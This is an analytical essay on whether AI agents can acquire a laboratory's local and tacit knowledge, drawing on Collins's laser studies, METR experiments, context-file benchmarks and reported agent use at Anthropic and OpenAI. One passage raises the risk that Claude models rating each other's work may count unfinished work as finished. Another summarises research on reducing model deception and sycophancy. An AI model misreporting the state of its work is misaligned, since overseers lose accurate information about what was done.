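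If a guide takes *F* hours to write and saves *s* hours of teaching for each of *N* readers, it is worth writing when *Ns* is greater than *F*. Suppose a guide to a laboratory's datasets would take 40 hours to write and save two hours of teaching per newcomer. It would need 20 readers to save as much time as it took to write. A laboratory that hires five people a year would take four years to reach that number, and by then much of the guide would be out of date, so its staff sensibly explain the datasets in person. But if 1,000 AI instances read the guide in its first week, it would save 2,000 hours, 50 times as long as it took to write.

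(A laboratory could avoid the guide by copying an instance that already knew the datasets. But laboratories start many instances with an empty context, and every one of those is another reader.)

The economists' argument implies that a laboratory staffed largely by AI will write down far more than one staffed by people, even if the knowledge itself is the same. Lopopolo's team at OpenAI did this when it moved what its engineers knew into files for its agents. The argument also implies that a laboratory's current files are a poor guide to how much its staff could record if they had a good reason.

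The TEA laser fits this argument only in part. The Canadians published too little because they gained nothing by helping rivals, and a different incentive would have changed that. But a laboratory that had never noticed that the length of a wire mattered could not have warned others about it, whatever its incentives.

MIT's Radiation Laboratory shows what a large organisation can write down when it decides to. As the Second World War ended, its leaders arranged for the staff to record what they had learned about radar and microwave electronics before returning to their universities. The government paid for the work, and the physicist Louis Ridenour was editor-in-chief. McGraw-Hill published the resulting Radiation Laboratory Series between 1947 and 1953, in 28 volumes including an index. Lee DuBridge, the laboratory's director, wrote in the foreword that the editors and writers had agreed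 to stay at MIT for six months or more after the laboratory's other work was finished.

Recording the laboratory's knowledge in the books took about 1% as much work as acquiring it, assuming that 200 people spent six months each on the books and that the laboratory's staff rose evenly to nearly 4,000 over its five years. The writing would then have taken 100 person-years and the research about 10,000.

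But the laboratory could take its best people off research to write because the research was over. During a surge, the same people are needed for both research and writing. Many readers also had to wait two years or more for the volumes they wanted, which did little harm because the principles of microwave circuits change slowly. And the books taught general radar engineering, such as how to design a receiver, but not the details of working at the Radiation Laboratory, such as which of its oscilloscopes to avoid. The series is good evidence that a laboratory can record its general technical knowledge with a reasonable amount of effort, but much weaker evidence that it can do the same for local knowledge.

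### What an instance could learn from the records

Suppose an AI instance joins a laboratory that does its research on computers, and it can read every log, message and line of code. Collins's five obstacles would affect it very differently.

The instance should have the least trouble with concealed knowledge, because logs have no page limit and an employer does not need to hide its methods from its own AI. It could have checked the quality of Checkhov's sapphire before anyone began three weeks of work on it. It would still miss things that people prefer not to write down, such as doubts about a colleague's results. If it asked about these, it might get the kind of answer that British physicists gave their visitors.

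Reading helps less with mismatched salience. If the instance could have compared the Moscow and Glasgow notebooks, it could have found that one group pumped out its chamber for half as long as the other. It would also have found many other differences, without knowing which ones mattered. It could ask a colleague, but only if it suspected there was something to ask about. A better method is for an experienced colleague to watch the instance work, as Checkhov watched the Glasgow group, and interrupt when it does something odd. This takes an expert's time, but if the laboratory then copies the instance, the expert needs to do this only once for each kind of work.

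Nobody who relied on Collins's middlemen managed to build the laser, though the middlemen could presumably describe it. An instance that has only read about a procedure and writes a guide for other instances is in the same position. The laboratory would do better to have it carry out the procedure successfully first, so that its notes include whatever it had to discover along the way.

Ostensive knowledge is less of an obstacle on a computer than in a workshop, because a researcher can usually show the instance the thing itself. For example, she can give it the graph of a training run that later failed and mark where she began to worry. The instance can also use the logs to count how many attempts earlier researchers needed, which is the measure of difficulty that Collins wanted physicists to publish. It can learn from this not to trust the first value that comes up three times in a row,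 but only if it makes the count and acts on it.

Nobody can tell the instance about unrecognized knowledge, because nobody knows they have it. Complete records may reveal it, but only if what the laboratory did varied. If half of the training runs used a certain setting and failed much less often than the rest, the instance can notice this and test it. If every run used the setting, there is nothing to compare, and the instance can learn the setting's effect only by changing it in a new experiment.

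One British group built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run, and gave up. Software offers a way round this problem, because a laboratory can copy a program together with every setting and every version of the software it depends on. This also copies any important habit built into the setup, even if nobody has recognised it. But when the laboratory buys different chips or rewrites the program, something that had always worked can stop working for no obvious reason.

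Nearly everything discussed so far is relational tacit knowledge, which somebody could in principle write down. Somatic, or bodily, knowledge hardly arises in research that consists of writing and running code. The remaining kind is uncognized knowledge, particularly the part Collins calls collective. People acquire it through shared practice, but it is much less clear what an AI instance would need to acquire it.

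### Whether a language model can pick up collective knowledge

According to Taber's review of Collins's 2010 book, Collins located collective knowledge in society and regarded individuals as parasites on it. Someone cut off from the group would soon fall behind as its habits changed. Collins believed machines could not share in this knowledge because they did not take part in social life.

Collins returned to the question after ChatGPT appeared, in *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs Sociology of Knowledge* (2024). He granted that language models had made startling progress with language and might keep up with changing human knowledge by learning from the internet, but he still denied that this amounts to socialisation. A child learns what is true and what is acceptable by growing up among people, whereas a model first absorbs an enormous amount of text and its developers then try to correct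 its behaviour. He thought this was why models state falsehoods as fluently as facts. But he left open the possibility that future models could acquire something equivalent to an upbringing if they understood speech and recognised objects well enough.

The strongest reply to Collins uses one of his own examples. In his laser study, he argued that even algebra depends on unstated rules. A pupil has to know that *x* means the same in chalk as in print, and the same on Tuesday as on Monday, but that it may stand for a different number in the next problem. Any attempt to list these rules becomes a list of every use of *x* so far, which is no guide to the next one. He concluded that people learn to use symbols as they learn a language, not by collecting items of information. Language models now use *x* correctly in problems that nobody has set before. They learned to do so from examples rather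 than a list of rules, which is roughly how Collins said it had to happen, although they were not taught in a classroom.

In *The Agentification of Scientific Research* (2026), Qi, a physicist at Stanford, thinks the most important thing about language models is that they make know-how copyable. Expert judgement used to spread only through apprenticeship, because a textbook cannot fully convey how an expert works. A model trained on a vast record of people explaining, correcting and deciding can reproduce a good deal of that judgement, and anyone can then run a copy of the model.

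Qi's essay presents an argument, not an experiment, and it is more convincing about general know-how than about one laboratory's. Millions of people have written about algebra, but perhaps 30 know how a certain research group decides that a surprising result deserves a second look, and they settle most such cases in conversation. Qi stresses that papers leave out the failed attempts, the intermediate decisions and the practical tricks. He hopes that AI systems will encounter these through a form of shared practice, taking part in the work and beginning with the routine jobs that a new student would get. He also suggests that scientists might one day publish an AI agent alongside a paper, so that a reader could ask it why they chose one approximation over another. However, the TEA laser's inventor could not have equipped such an agent to explain things he had not noticed himself.

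A model that already has the general skill may need only some written rules and a few examples. Zhang gave his research agents notes on how 127 published papers open, describe the gap in earlier work and qualify their claims. Of these papers, 87 were exemplars from leading journals, an average of about four for each of the 22 journals the system covers. Sociologists usually learn a journal's style over years of reading and rejection, and most would find it hard to put fully into rules. Zhang wrote down part of it, including conventions on length and citation and each journal's priorities in peer review, and gave the agents the examples to imitate. He did not test how well this works, and he still counts tacit knowledge of a field among the agents' weaknesses. A laboratory could likewise write down the rules it can state and add good examples of its decisions, which might convey some of what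 the rules leave out.

Collins's career is evidence that a newcomer can learn a lot through conversation. He spent decades among the physicists who search for gravitational waves, without doing their experiments. In 2006 he and one of these physicists answered the same technical questions in writing, and nine researchers in the field tried to tell which was the physicist. Seven could not decide, and the other two chose Collins. He had learned to speak like one of the physicists entirely by talking with them and reading what they wrote, and an AI instance can do both. A laboratory could give its instances a similar test, with questions about its own work and long-serving staff as the judges. Passing would show that an instance had learned how its colleagues talk about their research, but not that it could do the research, since Collins passed without being able to run a detector.

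## What local knowledge is worth in software work, and whether written guidance supplies it

Software is a good place to measure the value of local knowledge, because a programmer who knows the code and one who is new to it can be timed fixing the same fault. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, made this comparison on a very small scale while developing a way to track AI progress.

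### Maintainers and newcomers on the same work

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) took five issues (requests to fix or add something) from one of METR's code repositories. The staff who maintained the repository had resolved these issues as part of their normal work. The researchers gave the same issues to contractors, skilled programmers who were new to the project. Maintainers then graded the contractors' work as they would a colleague's, from 0 for a fundamentally wrong approach to 1 for code they could accept as it stood.

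One issue contained two separate jobs, which made six tasks. Four of them have times for both groups.

| Task | Maintainer | Contractor | Extra time | Contractor's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A graph-drawing step that stopped with an error | 5 min | 81 min | 76 min | 1 |
| A missing adjustment in a statistical method | 20 min | 113 min | 93 min | 0.25 |
| One part of the two-part issue (slightly altered) | 5 min | 69 min | 64 min | 1 |
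| Simple comments in ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 88 min | 0.75 |

Kwa and colleagues report that the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. This comparison understates the gap on the statistical task, where the contractor's code still needed changes after nearly two hours. But the contractors spent some of the extra time on general rather than local knowledge, which a good language model already has. They had to learn what DVC was (a tool for tracking versions of data) and remind themselves how bootstrapping, a standard statistical method, works.

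The extra time is surprisingly steady, at 64 to 93 minutes whether the maintainer needed 5 minutes or 20. This looks more like a fixed delay of about 80 minutes to find one's way around before doing the job than like working slowly throughout.

Another check in the same research supports the same conclusion. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used set of programming problems from open-source projects, with estimates of how long each would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours learning the code. METR's contractors, who had not had that time, took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four problems estimated at under 15 minutes. But they took between two and three hours on two problems estimated at one to four hours, as predicted. Needing an extra hour or so to learn the code would matter a great deal on the short problems and hardly at all on the long ones.

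If newcomers to a project do need about 80 minutes to find their way around, a thousand AI instances could all do so at the same time, and the laboratory would wait only 80 minutes. Copying one instance that had already done so would save computing power, but little time. However, the contractors learned only enough in 80 minutes to attempt one small task, and the grading showed that they still knew far less than the maintainers. When METR had both groups grade solutions, maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes for each and largely agreed with one another, with correlations of about 0.9. Contractors took 8 minutes and agreed much less, with correlations of 0.5 to 0.6. Learning to judge other people's work on a project evidently takes longer than learning to fix something in it.

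### What an AI's time horizon leaves out

The comparison also affects how to read METR's best-known measure of AI progress. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. Kwa and colleagues estimate it by fitting the formula

*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)),

where *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the time horizon and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and turns zero into one half, so the model succeeds half the time when *t* equals *h*.

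The result depends on whose time is used for *t*. METR mostly timed outsiders, on tasks designed to need little local knowledge, so a two-hour horizon means work that would take a skilled newcomer two hours, rather than an experienced employee on a familiar project. The ten files of comments were a five-minute job for a maintainer but took the contractor 93 minutes. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of about 39 minutes, so it should usually have managed a five-minute task, but it scored zero in all eight attempts. The contractor's time was a much better guide to how hard the task would be for the model.

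Tasks that were easy for maintainers were hard for both the contractors and the models, but for different reasons. Contractors often did not know the tools. The models had that knowledge but did poorly with the wider codebase.

How a horizon converts into an experienced employee's time depends on whether newcomers lose a fixed amount of time or work more slowly throughout. In the table, contractors typically took about 12 times as long as maintainers. If that ratio also held for long tasks, a model with a 16-hour horizon could be expected to complete half of the tasks that take a maintainer 80 minutes. If newcomers instead lose a fixed 80 minutes, the equivalent is 14 hours and 40 minutes. The truth is probably in between, because a two-day task usually involves more of a project than a five-minute one, but four tasks are too few to show where. A longer horizon is therefore good evidence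 that a model's general skill has improved, but much weaker evidence of how well it would do a long-serving employee's job.

Kwa and colleagues suggest that an AI that could complete month-long tasks might be able to learn a company's ways as a new employee does, since new employees often begin to produce something of value after about a month. This is plausible if learning a company's ways is like any other long task, but METR's tasks come with clear goals and automatic scoring, and a newcomer learning how a laboratory works often has neither.

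### Experienced developers with AI tools

METR's second piece of evidence comes from developers who already had the local knowledge. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects were old and averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real issues that needed doing, and the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI on each one. The 246 issues took about two hours each. Most developers used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

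The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards believed it had saved them 20%.

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found some evidence for five, two of which concern local knowledge. The first is that the developers knew their projects very well. In the second half of the study, the developers rated their experience with each type of task before starting, and AI slowed them more on the tasks they knew best. The evidence for this is only moderate, and experience with a type of task includes general skill as well as local knowledge.

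The AI also lacked things the developers knew but had never written down. One developer said it behaved like a new contributor and made edits in the wrong places. Another said the developers knew what data their code would handle, and therefore which odd-looking line they had to keep for backward compatibility, but that this was very hard to convey to the model. These are developers' impressions, and nobody measured how much time they lost because the AI lacked this knowledge.

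AI helped developers more on work that was new to them. One, who was using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves changes to a project) for the first time, thought the work would have taken three more hours without AI. Another learned from Cursor about a testing function in the project. It makes sense that a tool with a lot of general skill but little local knowledge would help least when its user already has both.

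The models in this trial are long out of date, so the 19% figure is now mainly of historical interest. METR started a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025, but METR (2026) considers the results unreliable. Ten of the original developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. Another 47 newly recruited developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero effect.

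Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One avoided submitting issues that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long a task had taken. For these reasons, METR thinks its estimates probably understate the benefit. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to adjust for the missing tasks and people and estimates a 20% speed-up, but only by using assumptions that favour AI.

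The new trial gives a slight reason to doubt that missing local knowledge was the main problem. The newly recruited developers came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and younger ones, where there should be less unwritten history for an AI to miss. We might therefore expect them to gain more from AI than the original group, but their estimated gain was smaller. This is weak evidence, because the intervals are wide and many tasks are missing.

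### Tests of context files

If unwritten knowledge limits what an AI can do on a project, the obvious remedy is to write it down. Developers of more than 60,000 public repositories have added a context file such as AGENTS.md. Many AI companies recommend adding one, and several of their tools can write it automatically.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether context files help agents complete programming tasks. It used four agents, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 mini and a smaller open model, Qwen3-30B-Coder. The first set of tasks was 300 problems from 11 popular projects. None of the projects had a context file, so the researchers had each agent write one from the code. For the second set, they assembled 138 new tasks from 12 little-known projects whose developers had already written context files. Each agent attempted these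 tasks once without a file, once with a file written by a model and once with the developers' own.

Files written by models did not significantly change how many tasks the agents solved, but they raised the average cost by 20% on the popular projects and 23% on the others. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4%, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.21), and raised the cost by up to 19%. The developers' files still did significantly better than the models' (*p* = 0.038).

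Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, repeated the comparison with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, on 17 tasks from three projects. Each agent worked with no guidance, with the whole context file in its instructions, or with a set of files to consult as needed. Khatri ran every combination of model, task and guidance three times, but tested Claude on only 15 of the tasks.

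| Comparison with no guidance | Tasks | Change in success rate | Change in cost or time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gloaguen and colleagues: model-written file, popular projects | 300 | −0.5% | Cost up 20% |
| Gloaguen and colleagues: model-written file, little-known projects | 138 | −2% | Cost up 23% |
| Gloaguen and colleagues: developers' file, little-known projects | 138 | +2.4% | Cost up by at most 19% |
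| Khatri: developers' file, Claude | 15 | +2% | Faster on one project |
| Khatri: developers' file, GPT-5.5 | 17 | −2% | Little change |

The results in each of Khatri's rows differ by only one run. With the file, Claude passed 25 runs out of 45 instead of 24, and GPT-5.5 passed 29 out of 51 instead of 30. The experiment was also too small to reliably detect anything but a very large effect. Khatri calculates that it had only a 57% chance of detecting a 30-percentage-point improvement in the success rate. Detecting a 10-point improvement reliably would take 120 to 200 tasks.

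Gloaguen's team found no significant difference in success between agents working with and without a context file. Their results therefore don't support Bakal, who designed Yahoo's framework for skills and takes them as a sign that badly organised guidance makes agents less successful. Bakal also cites an earlier study in which context files cut agents' running time by 28% and their token use by 16%, which seems to contradict the higher costs that Gloaguen's team found.

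Khatri argues that such conflicts arise because the same task can be easy for one agent and hard for another. A file can change the outcome only on tasks that an agent sometimes passes and sometimes fails, and 6 of the 15 tasks that both agents attempted were like this for just one of them. Studies could therefore reach different conclusions just because they used different agents. This may partly explain the conflicts, but Gloaguen and colleagues saw higher costs with all four of their agents. Looking at what was in the files is probably more useful.

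### Whether the files held anything new

A context file that a model writes from the code can contain only what was in the code or what the model already knew, so at best it could save the next agent from having to search. In tests by Gloaguen and colleagues, nearly all the files that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 wrote included a project overview, but agents with a file took about as many steps to reach the first relevant piece of code as agents without one. GPT-5.1 mini took longer, partly because it kept searching for the file and rereading it, even though the text was already in its context.

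Having a stronger model write the file did not reliably help either. When GPT-5.1 mini and Qwen used files by GPT-5.2 or Claude instead of their own, they did 2% better on the popular projects and 3% worse on the little-known ones. One would expect this if the files lacked information rather than good writing, because even a stronger model can't determine from the code alone why the team abandoned its previous design.

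The developers knew such things, which may be why their files did better. Agents also followed the files' instructions. They used uv, a tool for managing Python software, 1.6 times per task when the context file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. They used project-specific tools 2.5 times per task when the file mentioned them and fewer than 0.05 times otherwise. An agent can thus adopt a local convention after reading one line about it, whereas a new employee may need several reminders.

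The clearest example of useful local knowledge comes from opshin, a specialised compiler and one of Khatri's three projects. Its developers had written in their context file that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes to run. Without the file, Claude ran the full set an average of 3.7 times per attempt. With the file in its instructions, it ran them 2.4 times, and the time for an attempt fell from about 45 minutes to 34. An instance can easily learn how slow the tests are by running them, but not by reading the code, so each one that starts without the warning has to find out for itself. Khatri treats this result as exploratory, because he noticed the pattern only afterwards and it rests on five tasks. GPT-5.5 showed no such saving.

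Similar files could therefore save time on one project and waste it on another. A file saves the agent time when it contains a fact that would take long to discover, but one that mostly describes what is already in the code gives the agent more to read and more instructions to follow. Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents with context files ran more tests, searched more files and reasoned more, which accounts for the higher cost.

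The developers' files were also very short, averaging 641 words for projects that averaged 3,337 files of code. A maintainer knows far more than would fit in 641 words, and people seem to leave out some of the more important parts. Bakal cites a survey of 2,303 context files in which only 14.5% specified any governance or security constraints.

### What the tests could not measure

The tests were also poorly suited to measuring the value of local knowledge, because the researchers had removed much of the need for it. Many issues in the little-known projects were too vague for an agent to attempt, so Gloaguen and colleagues had another agent rewrite each one with a precise account of what the code should do. This made the tests fair, but it also removed the need to work out what a vague request means, which long-serving employees are good at.

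An agent passed if its code behaved correctly, but a reviewer in a real project might still reject that code because it ignores the project's style or lacks documentation. Becker and colleagues mention early evidence that agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often implement the main function an issue called for in some of the projects from their trial. The agents usually failed to meet all the requirements because they left out documentation and tests or broke formatting rules. A context file can easily state requirements like these, but tests of behaviour would not check whether the agent had met them.

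Khatri offers a different explanation for the lack of effect, arguing that the agents failed because they lacked skill, not knowledge. He examined failures in which an agent had nearly passed, and found that the real context file never turned one into a pass. In one case, the agent wrote an entire optimisation but introduced a subtle bug, which does look like a lack of skill. In another, the agent renewed a login credential only after a request had failed, when the task required renewing it in advance. Khatri counts this as a poor design choice, but a maintainer might well have known that the project needed credentials renewed in advance. If so, the agent lacked local knowledge, and the context file did not supply it.

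Stronger models could change these results in either direction. Both studies used models older than the strongest ones of autumn 2026. A stronger agent makes fewer ordinary programming errors, so missing knowledge should cause a larger share of the remaining failures, and good guidance should matter more. But a stronger agent may also be better at working out a project's conventions from its code, and so need less guidance. Some older models were slow to consult guidance even when they had been told about it. In one of METR's tasks, the instructions mentioned a document that explained how to use a piece of software, but agents typically guessed first and opened the document only after an error.

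The extra cost of a context file matters very little if the file saves any human effort. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the developers' files raised the average cost of a task from $1.15 to $1.30. Kwa and colleagues value an engineer's time at about $144 an hour, so a file is worth the extra 15 cents if it saves an engineer more than about four seconds of correction per task, even if the agent solves no more tasks. Neither study measured how much correction the agents' work would have needed, so we don't know whether the files save that much. The results do suggest that a laboratory shouldn't bother with overviews that a model has written from the code.

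### Choosing among skills

A laboratory with many kinds of work can't fit all its guidance in one short file. The usual solution is a library of skills, from which an agent loads only what it needs. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much these skills help on tasks in fields including science, finance, programming and office work. Each task comes with relevant skills and an automatic check of the result.

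SkillsBench scores are not directly comparable between papers that used different versions of the benchmark, even when the papers call it by the same name. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) notes that the task set has changed since its first release. Version 1.1 has 87 tasks, of which 79 were in an earlier set of 86, and some of those 79 now have different instructions or skills.

A more serious problem is that tests usually give the agent the right skill. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) notes that nearly all the evidence on skills comes from such tests, and that the agents in them also start with no memory of earlier work. A working agent has to pick from whatever skills its employer has installed. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the right skill raises an agent's chance of success by 20 percentage points and a wrong one lowers it by 5. A test that supplies the right skill will show a gain of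 20 points, but an agent that picks correctly 60% of the time will gain only 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 5 = 10 points on average. The gain may shrink further as the library grows, because there are more wrong skills to pick.

A large laboratory might need thousands of skills. People who know a laboratory well rarely have to think about which of its rules applies to a job, so knowing which rule applies is itself local knowledge that a library of skills does not supply.

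Models can also write skills for themselves. This differs from writing an overview of the code, because an agent that has just failed at a task may have learned something that was not in the code, such as how long the tests take. Anthropic's dreaming feature depends on this. One way to test it is to give an agent several tasks of the same kind and see whether what it wrote after the first helps with the rest. SkillLearnBench, another set of tasks, allows this comparison because it groups its tasks into families. A skill written by an expert should still be better when the lesson comes from something the agent has not yet experienced.

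*SkillBuffBench* proposes a way to separate these effects. Each agent attempts the tasks with no skill, with a skill an expert chose, and with a library of skills from which it must choose for itself. It does this with and without memory of earlier work, because an agent that remembers a similar job may already know what the skill contains. The plan covers the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and open models from Chinese developers, each with four sets of agent software. The November 2026 version describes the method and tasks but does not yet give results. The tasks come from researchers in materials science and biology, who also supply the skills they use in their own work, so the results should be more relevant to a research surge than tests on programming issues.

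## What AI laboratories report about agents doing their own research

AI companies are the most likely place for a research surge, and in September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures on how much of their research AI agents do. These agents work with private code, on problems that nobody has simplified for a test. If missing local knowledge holds agents back, the effect should be visible at these companies.

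### What there is to know in an AI laboratory

Some local knowledge consists of small technical details. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reprints a researcher's plan for retraining Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. The plan calls for a slow version of one calculation because faster versions skip a step that this family of models needs, which corrupts the measure of error that training tries to reduce. An AI agent's plan for the same job also calls for the slow version. Gemma is public, so the researcher and the agent could both have read about the problem. When a company's unreleased model has a quirk like this, the only record may be a message between two engineers.

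A laboratory also knows what it has already tried. An outsider who can't see the 20 variations that made no difference will probably repeat several of them.

It also has well-tuned baselines, which are existing methods adjusted to work as well as they can. Suppose a standard method scores 70 with careful tuning and 64 without it. A new method that scores 67 looks like progress to someone who has only the untuned version, but it is worse than the tuned one. This was part of what Aschenbrenner meant when he wrote that academics lack the leading companies' accumulated knowledge.

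Judgement about which experiments are worth running is harder to classify. In Aschenbrenner's story, a senior researcher could predict the results of the experiments that an intern kept proposing, which has two possible explanations. The researcher may have seen the laboratory run similar experiments, in which case an agent could find the results in the logs. Or he may have had a good general sense of how models respond to training, which he could take to a rival company and which a better model might have in its weights from the start.

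The same ambiguity affects any figure on how often people help agents, because a person may be telling an agent a fact about the laboratory, making a decision that the agent would have made badly even with all the facts, or correcting an ordinary slip. Suppose 1,000 instances each need ten minutes of help a day. The total is 167 hours, slightly more than 20 experts can provide in an eight-hour day. If facts about the laboratory make up 80% of the help and the laboratory changes slowly, the experts can supply each fact once for all the copies, and the total falls towards 33 hours a day. If such facts make up only 20% of the help, the total stays above 130 hours until somebody trains a better model.

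### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is a prototype measure of how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude performs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale developed by Epoch AI, a research institute. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where an AI finds a problem, decides what to do about it, develops and tests a solution, and puts it into use with no human involved. At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises.

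Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. By August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or AL4, so people were still closely directing roughly two-thirds of it. Anthropic found no area at AL5.

The rise shows that a lack of local knowledge did not stop Claude from leading a quarter of the work, but it does not show how Claude got the knowledge it needed. Anthropic's models improved over those six months. Its staff may also have written more down for the agents, or learned to choose tasks that need little explanation.

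A high-level prompt can reflect a lot of knowledge. A researcher with three years at the company may spend a morning deciding that a particular comparison is worth making, then ask for it in one sentence. Claude does most of the work, so the task may well count as AL4, even though deciding to do it required nearly all the local knowledge involved. The scale measures how much of a task the AI performs, so two tasks at the same level may have needed very different contributions from people.

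Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records, and says in its September post on the pace of AI development that its own models made the ratings. A Claude model that mistakes unfinished work for finished work may do the same when it rates another Claude model's work. Having people rate a sample of the same records would show how much this matters.

Even so, work records are probably better evidence than staff surveys. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 relied on a staff survey about the use of its models. METR (2026) reviewed the report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It objected to the sample size and wording, and noted that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. In METR's own trial, developers believed AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down.

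Alongside the index, Anthropic published what may be the most useful number for understanding a research surge. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. Nobody can have taught them individually, so they must have got nearly all their local knowledge from prompts, files and the work of other agents. This is roughly what we would expect from the argument for copying an onboarded instance. However, many of the agents may have had narrow jobs that required very little local knowledge.

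Anthropic has also tried to measure judgement directly. Its *When AI builds itself*, published in June, argued that public tests can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and offered internal evidence. According to a summary by gentic.news, this included a comparison of the next steps that people and models chose in research sessions. The best model's choice was better than the person's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026. A session already under way presumably contains much of the background, so the comparison measures judgement more than local knowledge. According to the same summary, people are still better at some things, including choosing which problems matter and recognising a dead end.

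### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work.

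The best evidence about local knowledge is that OpenAI's researchers now ask people for technical help less often. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments weren't running properly. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted less in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that the questions moved to. Staff report that agents are very good at troubleshooting the company's internal research infrastructure.

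These are the sort of questions that newcomers ask, and many of the answers must be specific to OpenAI. The decline is fair evidence that agents can learn much of a laboratory's explicit local knowledge from its code and logs, though some of the questions may have needed only general debugging skill. The decline also suggests that agents could shorten onboarding for human recruits, whose colleagues would have fewer questions to answer. If so, a company comparing its AI instances with human newcomers would have to assume a shorter human ramp-up time than it would have a few years ago.

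Agents still needed help with longer tasks. In the latest six months of OpenAI's data, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Occasional interventions could produce this result. If people stepped in at random about once per nine hours' worth of work, half of six-hour tasks would include an intervention, so the true intervention rate is probably a little higher.

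OpenAI's figures do not separate interruptions that supplied local knowledge from those that supplied judgement or corrected an error. A researcher may have interrupted to say that a dataset was out of date, that the experiment was too small to show anything, or that the agent had misread a file. She may also have changed her mind about what she wanted, which would not be the agent's fault. The figure also covers only successful tasks, so it leaves out any that failed because nobody supplied a missing fact.

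People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue. High-level planning makes up a tiny share of what the agents write. Usage figures don't show whether the agents are bad at planning or the company wants people to make these decisions however good the agents are.

### Ten problems with a written briefing

Chen and two colleagues, one of them at Anthropic, gave agents, in writing, nearly everything they needed to know. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had to find training methods that reduce ten common faults in AI models, such as deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests. The agents worked on small open models, and each method could use one graphics processor for about 30 minutes.

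For each fault, four other agents first read the research literature and wrote a shared survey. Each entry was a short guide to reproducing a method, with the necessary steps and settings. Five research agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Their briefing defined the fault, listed the tests for it, gave the untreated model's score on each test and stated the rules. The agents posted every result and its code to a shared forum and leaderboard.

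If a model scores *b* before retraining and *s* afterward on a test whose maximum is 1, the method has closed (*s* − *b*)/(1 − *b*) of the gap to a perfect score. The agents' overall score was the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five tests. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three tests scores 40%, whereas an ordinary average would give it 57%. If a method fails to improve the result on even one test, its overall score is zero.

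Each agent started a new session for every method it tried, with an empty context and a file of notes on what it had done so far. With roughly 150 scored methods for each fault, a typical agent must have onboarded itself from the files about 30 times in two days, so written records can be enough to bring a new instance up to date quickly. But the laboratory was only two days old, and the leaderboard recorded nearly everything that had happened in it.

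Chen and colleagues also tested how much the shared knowledge helped by removing one part at a time from runs on a single fault. The agents closed 17.1% of the gap without the forum, compared with 23.3% with it, and 20.7% without the literature survey, compared with 29.4% with it. Removing internet access made no detectable difference. Each result comes from a single run, so these are only hints, but the forum is one of the few pieces of local knowledge in AI research whose value anyone has tried to measure.

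For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the faults. They could spend up to eight hours on each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, mainly because the human researchers could not test their ideas and improve them. For three of the faults, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities. One bad test result is enough for a zero, and a researcher who had seen that result could have tried to fix the problem. The agents also benefited from luck. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best score would on average be about 2.6 standard deviations above the method's true value. Luck can't explain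 all of the agents' success, since for every fault their top method also did better than the untreated model on a test the agents had never seen.

Human ideas did not help the agents either. In 30 runs that began from a researcher's proposal, the agents did about as well as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. This suggests that a lack of good starting ideas was not what limited them. But an agent that can score dozens of ideas in two days loses little by starting with a poor one, so the result may not apply to research where a single attempt takes a month.

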